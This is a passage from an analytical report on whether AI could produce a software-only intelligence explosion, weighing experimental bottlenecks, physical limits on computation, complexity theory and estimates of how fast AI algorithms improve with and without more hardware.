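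Still, Loosemore and Goertzel are right that experimental speed isn't fixed. The cost of reading a genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude within a few decades, mainly because people invented better ways to do it. But Loosemore and Goertzel need a very large speedup. They suggest that at a thousand times human intelligence, a thousand years of science could arrive in one year, provided that experimental speed doesn't become a significant factor within that range. Their critics dispute that condition. Making experiments ten times as fast would be a major achievement, but it would still leave the overall speedup far below a thousand.

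### What waiting does to the total

The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out the general rule in the 1960s, for programs in which only some of the work can go faster. Let w be the share of a project's time that consists of unavoidable waiting, and suppose everything else goes s times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

A ten-year project might include two years, or 20 percent, of unavoidable waiting. If thinking and all the other work go ten times as fast, the other eight years shrink to 0.8 and the project takes 2.8 years, which is 3.6 times as fast. If they go a hundred times as fast, the project takes 2.08 years, which is 4.8 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast thought, it still takes two years, so the maximum speedup is five times. The same rule applies to the earlier example of a research project in which AI speeds up only the coding.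 There, 60 percent of the time counts as waiting, so the maximum speedup is about 1.7 times.

By the same rule, one long project can go a hundred times as fast only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than 1 percent of its original length. This quantifies Amodei's doubt about 100 years of biology in a single year, at least for work that has to happen in sequence. But Amdahl's law treats the waiting as fixed, and Loosemore and Goertzel would answer that a cleverer scientist can shorten it. If better methods cut the two years of waiting to one, the maximum speedup rises from five to ten. The law is consistent with their argument, but it shows that once thinking is very fast, almost all further gains have to come from shorter experiments.

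The economist Charles Jones applies a similar idea, which he calls weak links, to whole economies. If production requires many different tasks that can't replace one another (complements, in this report's terms), the slowest tasks limit total output. Cutting the cost of the other tasks toward zero helps less and less. Software that cost nothing would be of limited use to a drug company whose main problem is that trials take years.

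Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. On 9 September 2026, it gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last large test before approval. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug that came from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including three and a half years from the start of the final trial. Even if AI cut the time before that trial to almost nothing, development would be only about 2.9 times as fast.

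Better drugs could shorten some trials. Amodei points out that many trials are slow because the drugs in them barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug with five times the effect needs about one twenty-fifth as many patients. The COVID vaccines, which worked very well, were approved in nine months, and Amodei thinks approval could have taken about two. But those trials could also finish quickly because so many people were catching the disease. Lung scarring usually gets worse over months and years, and trials of drugs against it commonly follow each patient's breathing for about a year. A company can recruit patients sooner by using more hospitals, and AI can analyse the results in a day. To shorten the year of follow-up, somebody would have to find an early sign that reliably predicts how patients will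 be breathing at the end of the year, and then check it against patients whom doctors had followed for the full year.

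## Whether information can change arbitrarily fast

A lung trial needs its year of follow-up because lungs change slowly. Changing an AI's weights doesn't require waiting for a biological process, and the argument for a Singularity through software alone assumes that such information can change arbitrarily fast. Taken literally, that assumption is physically false.

Information is always stored in something physical. In a computer's working memory, a bit (a single 0 or 1) is stored as a tiny electric charge, and changing the bit means moving the charge. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, started from this fact and worked out how fast a computer of any design could be.

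### Energy, heat and the speed of light

Quantum mechanics sets one limit on how fast information can change. For a bit to change, its physical carrier has to move into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the old one. *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (Margolus and Levitin, 1998) showed that this takes at least πħ/(2E), where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

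The simplest case shows where the formula comes from. Let a bit be an equal combination of two quantum states, one with no energy and one with energy 2E, so that its average energy is E. Quantum states oscillate faster at higher energy. The two states start in step, and the bit has flipped once they are half a cycle apart, which happens after πħ/2E. With less energy, the flip takes longer.

A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

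2E / πħ

elementary operations a second. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, allows about 6 × 10³³. Dividing the energy among more components doesn't raise the total, because each component then runs more slowly. An older limit depends on the spread of a system's energy rather than its average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, proved that some systems can come as close as anyone likes to the limit that the two set together.

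Lloyd applied the formula to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that uses its entire mass as energy. By E = mc², that is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Nobody is likely to build one, because its memory would be a plasma at around a billion degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's figure by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

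Heat sets another limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least

k T ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At room temperature this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026). The reason is that a 0 and a 1 both end up as the same blank value. The information about which one was there has to go somewhere, and it goes into the random motion of molecules. A machine that can shed 1,000 watts of heat at room temperature could therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second. Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, however. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run entirely on reversible steps, which lose no information and so have no minimum energy cost. Even a reversible computer would have to erase its errors.

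The last limit is the speed of light, c. A signal needs at least 2R/c to cross a machine of radius R, which is a microsecond for a machine 300 metres across. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that light travels 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100 chip, so a signal would take more than 1,800 cycles to cross that machine. If an AI ran on computers on opposite sides of the Earth, a change at one would take at least about a fifteenth of a second to reach the other, assuming the signal followed the surface.

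### How much room the limits leave

Present hardware is extremely far from some of these limits and very close to others.

| Quantity | Physical limit | Present hardware | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary operations a second, per kilogram | 10⁴⁰ in ordinary matter | Roughly 10¹⁸ | About 10²² |
| Energy to erase a bit, compared with reading or writing one in memory | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 5 × 10⁻¹² joules | About 2 billion |
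| Energy to switch a transistor reliably | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules | 3 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules | About 100 |
| Speed of a signal | 300,000 km a second | 210,000 km a second in optical fibre | About 1.4 |

The first row assumes a chip that weighs about a kilogram with its mounting and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful arithmetic operations a second, each made up of a few thousand elementary operations. The transistor figures come from *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026). Their limit is over a hundred times Landauer's, because thermal motion would too often flip a switch that used less energy. Ho and colleagues add the energy lost in wires and estimate, with large uncertainty, that chips of the present type could become about 200 times as efficient. Getting much further would require a different kind of chip.

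The fibre figure is from Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018). He expects computing to get many orders of magnitude faster, but thinks communication has essentially reached its limit. If he is right, very fast thought will have to happen in small machines.

Some published estimates overstate the gap between the energy computers use and the physical minimum. *Photons = Tokens* finds that generating a word fragment takes about 10¹⁹ times Landauer's minimum, but that minimum covers only the dozen or so bits in the finished fragment, not the billions of intermediate results that the chip erases along the way. The human brain is a more useful comparison because we know it works. It runs on about 20 watts (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026), a fiftieth of what one AI chip draws.

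The laws of physics would therefore permit machines vastly faster than today's, but almost all of that speedup would require new hardware, so it can't support the software-only claim. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a training program achieves 4 × 10¹⁴, perfect programming could make it about 2.5 times as fast. Storing the numbers in fewer bits may speed it up by another small factor. Beyond that, a programmer has to get the same result from fewer operations.

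### Rewriting a model and improving it

Information can change very fast even on present chips. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip writes 3 terabytes a second to its own memory, together they can replace every weight in about a fortieth of a second. At Ho and colleagues' figure for memory access, this takes about 80 joules, which a 1,000-watt chip uses in less than a tenth of a second. Fetching the new weights from another computer at 50 gigabytes a second would take 40 seconds.

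Now suppose nobody has the new weights yet. The developer has to find them by training the model on 20 trillion words or word fragments. By the earlier rule of thumb, this takes

6 × (1 trillion) × (20 trillion) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, needs 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. At 1,000 watts a chip, the cluster uses nearly four trillion times as much energy as the rewriting did.

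The rule of thumb is for networks that use every weight on every fragment, and many recent models use only some of them. The memory and network speeds are round figures for current equipment. The 35-day figure is for chips that run without interruption, and it doesn't include the experiments that led to the training method. A tenfold error in any of these figures would still leave an enormous difference between rewriting and training.

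More chips would shorten the training, but only up to a point. Suppose the program shifts the weights after every 20 million fragments, so that training takes a million steps of three seconds each. With 30 times as many chips, a step might take a tenth of a second and the whole run 28 hours, if the chips could exchange their results that quickly. But each step has to start from the weights the previous step produced. Sandberg calls such a chain of dependent steps the critical path, and its length limits the speed of a computation however many processors work on it. For example, adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 steps on one processor. With enough processors it takes 10 rounds, and adding more can't reduce that number if each processor adds two numbers at a time.

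Finding good weights is slow because nearly all possible weights are useless. Twenty-five 16-bit weights contain 400 bits, which have 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰) possible settings. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. Even a computer made of everything in the universe could therefore not have tried every setting of 25 weights by now. Training works with a trillion weights because it adjusts them to reduce the measured error instead of trying every setting.

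In practice, the premise is close to true for copying an improvement that already exists, but the time it takes to find a new one depends on how good the search is.

### What mathematics says about search

Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A lower bound is a number of steps that no algorithm of a given kind can improve on. For instance, any method that sorts N names by comparing them in pairs needs roughly N log N comparisons in the worst case, no matter how intelligent the programmer is.

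A standard example of a hard search is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three must hold". There are 2ⁿ combinations of choices. With 100 choices, a computer testing a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the record in August 2026 was a method whose running time grows like 1.307ⁿ. Ignoring smaller factors, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps for 100 choices, or about seven minutes on the same computer.

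This comparison supports people who emphasize software, since no faster computer could have saved so much time. But the running time still doubles with every two or three additional choices, so a computer twice as fast can handle only two or three more choices in the same time.

P versus NP is the question of whether a much better method exists for such problems. P is the set of problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the set for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. If the two sets were the same, and the algorithms were practical, finding a solution would be about as easy as checking one. An AI could then search directly for the shortest program that explains a set of data, and the software-only claim would look much stronger.

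Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that they differ at 96 percent. A proof that they differ would not rule out an intelligence explosion, since people are intelligent even though human brains presumably can't solve every NP problem quickly. Gwern's point about worst cases also applies here. Sandberg notes that engineers already use 3-SAT programs to design circuits, although no known method is fast on every case.

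### The results of autumn 2026

Until October 2026, many researchers assumed that 3-SAT was harder than P ≠ NP alone would imply. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, held that its running time must grow at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. Researchers might keep lowering the base of the record running time, 1.307ⁿ, but they could never get it all the way to 1. OpenAI's model refuted this with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion with an algorithm that also counts the solutions.

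Researchers had used the hypothesis, and a stronger version that failed with it, to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithms, such as finding a large group of people in a network who all know one another. Those arguments have now lost their basis, but Computational Complexity stresses that their conclusions could still be true. It also stresses that the new algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through many cities.

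The new algorithm also has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store a problem large enough for the algorithm to help.

Another October result had a similarly small effect. Two mathematicians, building on an idea from an Anthropic model, refuted a long-standing assumption about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Their method reduces the number of steps for a list of length n from about n² to n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 percent of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead. Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for the hundreds of results that OpenAI released that month, though he expected some to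 follow once people understood the ideas.

The speed of discovery is better evidence for the software-only claim than the discoveries themselves. Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly a tenth of them, using about three hours of heavy computation per solution. Some of these problems had occupied communities of researchers for years. In mathematics, finding a valuable piece of information can now take hours, and experts need much longer to understand the proofs than the model took to produce them. But the three hours don't include the computation used to train the model.

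In November, AI also began to prove lower limits on the number of steps a computation needs. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a second of sound, into its frequencies. Since the 1960s the standard method had taken about N log N steps for N measurements, and OpenAI's October release reduced this very slightly. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that on 24 November OpenAI proved that the fewest steps any method can take is close to N times the square root of log N. For a million measurements, log N is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so if constant factors are equal, the best possible method is only about four or five times as fast as the one from the 1960s. After decades with almost no change, the question went from its first improvement to its final answer in seven weeks, and no further substantial reduction in the number of steps is possible.

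This floor holds for linear circuits, in which each step can only add multiples of earlier numbers. Most practical methods work this way, but the proof doesn't cover programs that use other kinds of steps.

The same day, OpenAI proved another lower limit, on the number of steps needed for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computation in training an AI model. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the ordinary method and about n^2.25 by the best possible method. For n = 10,000, that is 10¹² steps versus 10⁹. In theory, the best method could therefore be a thousand times faster, but methods of this kind usually have so much overhead that programmers prefer simpler ones.

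Even this limit applies only to one exactly specified task, so it does not set a minimum for training, let alone for intelligence. A developer who finds that the task takes too much computation can change it, for example by using smaller tables, accepting approximate products, or choosing training text from which the model learns more with each multiplication.

A small change to a task can also remove its floor. The determinant of a table of numbers has the same formula as the permanent, except that some of the plus signs become minus signs. A computer can easily find the determinant of a large table, but in November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. Intelligence is much less precisely defined than either, and people recognize it in many ways of reaching a goal. To prove a floor for intelligence,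 a mathematician would have to define the goal and then rule out every way of reaching it.

### Is faster thinking more intelligent?

If better algorithms made an AI a thousand times as fast on the same chips, it might not be more intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. He asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent, and he observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

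Hutter imagines AIs living in a simulated world. If the AIs and their world both speed up by the same factor, they notice nothing, because their thoughts and the events around them still happen in the same order. If only the AIs speed up, they have more time to think about each thing they observe, so they should make better decisions. He suspects there may be a limit to what extra thinking can achieve with a limited amount of information.

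Hutter's distinction matters less for the Singularity than for the meaning of "intelligence". If an AI did a century's worth of mathematics in a week, people couldn't follow it, even if no single step was beyond a good human mathematician. Hutter himself expects outside observers to find a sped-up society incomprehensible. A faster program can also give better answers. A chess program that needs half as many operations for each position can use the saved time to look further ahead, which usually makes it play better.

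Intelligence might also have a maximum. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a player who never loses can't improve, however fast the computer. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no existing computer could come close to finding it by searching every line of play. Chess programs beat the best human players without it, so an unreachable maximum doesn't prevent superhuman ability.

Hutter and a colleague proposed a general measure of intelligence, from 0 to 1, based on how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no real computer can run it. Whether progress toward that maximum looks like an explosion depends on the scale. An AI whose score rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 seems to be slowing down, but on the scale 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, it rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Hutter thinks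 the original scale is more natural, at least for chess, but a tiny lead might decide who wins a competition. He doubts that people are already near the maximum, though he can't rule it out.

Hutter also considers nearly the same software-only claim, in which a society of AIs has fixed computing resources and improving algorithms, and writes that an intelligence explosion there "seems implausible". His main reason is that an AI with bounded computation has bounded intelligence. A fixed set of chips can run only so many operations a second, so for any given task there must be a best program, and improvement has to stop when somebody finds it. This rules out infinite intelligence on fixed hardware, but still allows a program far more capable than any person. Hutter doesn't estimate how good the best program would be.

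## How much software progress has depended on more hardware

Nobody knows how good the best program for a fixed set of chips would be, but several groups have estimated how fast AI software has improved. People who expect a software intelligence explosion usually start from these estimates. However, developers kept adding chips while the software improved, so some of what was counted as software progress may have depended on the extra chips.

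### Measuring what compute doesn't explain

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency because they can't observe it directly. They first work out how a model's ability rises with training compute when the methods stay the same. Then they compare an old model with a new one, subtract the gain that the extra compute should have produced, and credit the rest to software. Economists measure technological progress in a similar way, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't account for.

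Suppose that with 2022 methods, every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's test score. A 2024 model uses ten times as much compute as a 2022 model and scores 20 points more. The extra compute accounts for 10 of those points. Gaining the other 10 with the old methods would have taken another tenfold increase in compute, so algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

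That tenfold gain includes the effect of everything except the compute used in the final training run. Some of it may come from a better network design, some from better data, and some from training text chosen to resemble the test. If the new model learned from the output of a larger one, researchers usually leave out the larger model's compute, which makes the new one look extremely efficient. The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on a small computer as on a large one. If the saving is bigger on large computers, part of the gain counted as software would disappear without the extra chips.

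### Three estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this approach to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They considered only pretraining, the main training run on text, and they measured ability by how well each model predicted passages from Wikipedia and newspapers. They started from a known formula in which a model's error depends on its number of weights, N, and the number of word fragments in its training text, D:

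error = a / N^α + b / D^β

They then let N and D grow by a fixed percentage every year, as though later models had more weights and more text than they did. The percentages that best matched the models' actual errors gave the rate of software progress. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is roughly a threefold gain a year.

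At this rate, algorithmic efficiency would have risen 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so hardware contributed more than software even by this estimate. Ho and colleagues separately attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to larger scale. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a similar result for 809 models from 2022 to 2025. Scale alone explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, though companies' own techniques mattered considerably for other models.

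Ho and colleagues were wary of the 22,000-fold figure. They never observed such a large saving in their data, and they warned that recent methods might do little for small models. Their estimate is also out of date, because it ends before developers came to rely heavily on post-training, which is everything they do to a model after the main training run, including practice on tasks that a computer can check.

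*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of ability, which captures some of the progress in post-training. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task, in human working time, at which a model fails half of its attempts. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold a year.

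To isolate the effect of compute, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The developers had used nearly the same methods for every model in a family. Ten times as much compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, compute would have had to grow almost 14-fold a year to lengthen the horizon 3.3-fold. Compute actually grew about fourfold, which leaves a factor of roughly 3.5 for software.

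Anson Ho gave a much higher figure in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, where his best guess for all stages of training was tenfold a year. He based it on a review of existing studies rather than a new calculation, and suggested it could easily change.

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Yearly gain | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | Statistical fit to errors in predicting text | About 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95 percent, with updated data) |
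| Whitfill and colleagues | Pretraining and some post-training, 2019 to 2025 | Growth in time horizon that compute doesn't explain | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 (95 percent) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All training, as of early 2026 | Judgment based on earlier studies | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80 percent) |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Ho thinks early reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, brought a gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. The 2024 estimate excludes gains of this kind. Newer estimates also tend to use test scores, which developers can raise by training on similar questions.

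The methods also have different weaknesses. Some researchers look for models that reach the same score with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them. So few models are suitable that the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold. Statistical fits are less erratic, but the 2024 fit assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

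The rise from threefold to tenfold is therefore poor evidence that software progress has sped up. Software probably improves several-fold a year by the usual measure, since such different methods agree on this. Their agreement doesn't establish how much of the improvement would occur with a fixed stock of chips.

### Taking the improvements out again

Ho himself found tenfold a year hard to reconcile with how people build models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Better data may explain much of the gap, as Millidge argued. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for another explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by testing the inventions themselves.

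They began with a tiny Transformer (3.6 million weights), the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older or alternative one and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error.

| Modern component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Newer formula for the output of each artificial neuron | 1.17-fold |
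| Newer way of marking the order of the words | 1.44-fold |
| Rescaling numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| Simpler way of rescaling them | 1.09-fold |
| Newer rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67-fold |
| Newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | Less than 1.05-fold |

The improvements also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with old versions of four components: the activation function, the encoding of word order, the normalization and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the components' separate savings predicted that the modern network would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to a modern car with a Ford Model T engine, which might run worse than the original Model T because the engine doesn't suit the other parts. Testing one old part at a time in this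 way would overstate the benefit of every modern part.

Next they trained networks of different sizes to see whether the savings depended on scale. As compute increased, the modern and retro Transformers improved at almost the same rate. The result was very different for the LSTM, the main type of language network before the Transformer. An LSTM processes text one fragment at a time and stores what it keeps from earlier fragments in a summary of fixed size, whereas a Transformer can access those fragments directly.

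All the networks had some error that no amount of training could remove. Above that minimum, the remaining error fell in proportion to

C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM,

where C is training compute. The exponents look similar, but the difference adds up. To match a Transformer that has ten times as much compute as before, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore becomes about 2.4 times as large with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments it grew from 7.9-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, it was about 77-fold.

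The second invention that depended on scale was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger network. With ten times as much compute, a developer who followed this advice would use about 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2, and they trained a model called Chinchilla that way. The two rules give similar results for a medium-sized training run, but the old one gets worse as runs grow. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the new rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

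Gundlach and colleagues then combined the gains for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers with the old recipe made training 352 times as efficient. The better recipe multiplied that by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6. Together, these changes made training about 3,360 times as efficient as in 2012, which is between 11 and 12 doublings. More than ten of those doublings came from the Transformer and the better recipe, the two inventions whose benefits grow with scale.

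The total was much lower for a very small model. The inventions that Gundlach and colleagues tested made it only 7.9 times as efficient, and including published estimates for better data and other improvements raised the total to about 76-fold. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the findings as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, though the current version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives about 2.1-fold for the frontier. Moore's law would make computers about 32 times as powerful in ten years, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress at 10¹⁶ operations may have been only about 20-fold. Software may therefore have improved more slowly than hardware on small computers.

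The difference also matters for regulation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency at that size triples every year, after five years a developer at the limit could do 243 times as much with the same compute. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the developer could do less than eight times as much, and the limit stays useful for much longer.

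### How far to trust the experiments

The frontier figures depend on a very long extrapolation, so small errors in the exponents have large effects. All the final experiments took three days on eight fairly old chips, and the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 level. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the Transformer's exponent and the LSTM's 25 percent smaller or larger, and kept the result measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of their abstract gave 6,930-fold where the current one gives 3,360-fold.

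The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers well, but few people have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Tuning their training settings might make them scale better. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in data or post-training, and their study stops in 2023, so it can't explain all of the tenfold estimate for 2026.

Their main conclusion is more robust than their totals, because the two scale-dependent inventions accounted for most of the progress in every variation they tried. Other evidence suggests that they may have understated the dependence on scale. They assumed that mixture-of-experts networks, which divide the weights into groups and use only a few groups for each word fragment, give a constant twofold saving in compute. Forethought cites two later studies that disagree about the size of the saving but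 agree that it grows with compute. One found a saving of about sevenfold at 10²² operations, and the other found about twentyfold at 10²⁰.

### Why an invention can need a large computer

Some inventions remove a limit that small models never reach. A small LSTM makes so many simple mistakes that a better memory would help it only a little. Once a larger LSTM has learned grammar and common facts, more of its remaining errors may come from forgetting earlier text, so the Transformer's ability to look back becomes more valuable. The Chinchilla recipe is a simpler case because it corrects a mistake that got worse as developers used more compute.

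Mixture-of-experts networks need enough text to train all their weights, even though they use only some of them at a time. In the LessWrong discussion *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a commenter cites experiments in which a network that used one eighth of its weights at a time cut compute about threefold, but needed about three times as much text per active weight to get the full benefit. With one thirty-second of the weights active, both factors were about six. A comparison that gives both kinds of network the same amount of text per active weight therefore understates the advantage of mixture-of-experts.

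Post-training may require a model of a certain minimum size, because a model benefits from practice on hard problems only if it already solves some of them, and a small model may almost never do so. Forethought therefore expects much of the recent progress in post-training to depend on scale too, but nobody has measured how the savings from post-training change with compute.

### When better algorithms stop helping

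The usual estimates treat ability as algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, or A × T. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative:

ability = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms help in full proportion while A is below T. Once A exceeds T, the computer is too small to use further improvements.

| Algorithms, A | Compute, T | Ability in the usual model, A × T | Ability in the extreme model, min(A, T) × T |
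|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With compute fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies ability by ten in both models. Raising it again to 1,000 adds nothing in the extreme model. But if compute then also rises to 1,000, ability increases a hundredfold, because the developer can now use the better algorithms. A software intelligence explosion on fixed chips could therefore raise ability at first but stop when A reached T, even if the AI kept inventing better algorithms forever.

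The same model shows how the usual measurement can go wrong. Suppose algorithms never improve, so A stays at 1,000, while compute grows from 100 to 200 to 400. Ability rises from 10,000 to 40,000 to 160,000. A researcher who assumes the usual model divides ability by compute, gets 100, 200 and 400, and wrongly concludes that algorithms have doubled in efficiency twice.

Gundlach and colleagues find a milder form of this problem in real networks. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use more compute every year but otherwise stay the same. Algorithmic efficiency seems to grow by about 63 percent a year when the series is compared with LSTMs, but not at all when it is compared with ordinary Transformers, because they assume the saving over those is always twofold. A developer who kept using an old network as the baseline could therefore report rapid software progress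 for years after the last useful invention.

Real algorithms don't have such a sharp cutoff. The Transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny experiments, so an invention can help much more on a large computer and still be useful on a small one. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 for a developer whose compute kept up with the trend, and 155-fold for one who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The second developer's efficiency still doubled about every 13 months, compared with every seven for the first. However, almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which can happen only once.

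Even under the extreme model, the software-only claim could be true if A is still far below T. AI developers now have vastly more compute than when they adopted the Transformer, and there may be many undiscovered methods that would already work at the present scale. Forethought uses this point to argue for a software intelligence explosion, since each increase in compute may make new methods useful, and researchers have explored the newest ones least. A LessWrong commenter made the same point by asking what would happen after a third invention like the first two. This is a reasonable hope, but past rates of progress can't show how many such inventions there are.

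### Did researchers find only what they were looking for?

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why the most valuable inventions have worked best on large computers. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would make good use of it. They had little reason to look for methods that worked best with a small, fixed amount of compute, and no way to test methods for computers that didn't exist yet. Economists call this directed technical change: inventors concentrate on whatever the available resources make profitable. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would have different incentives. It might find ways to get more and more out of the same training run, which people could have found earlier if they had needed them.

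Chinese developers made their models more efficient when chips were scarce, which gives this explanation some support, although they could also learn from stronger models. Anson Ho noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data was probably more of the reason than scale-dependent inventions were. If so, a good deal of software progress may be possible on fixed chips. But university researchers have had small budgets and strong incentives to use them well for years, and they haven't found an invention that lets a small training run match a frontier one. Ho suspects that such inventions are hard to find. He still considers a software intelligence explosion possible, but less likely than he did before he looked into the matter.

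Repeating Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on larger computers would show whether their extrapolation is right, but not whether researchers could have found other methods, because the experiments would only test inventions that people made while compute was growing.

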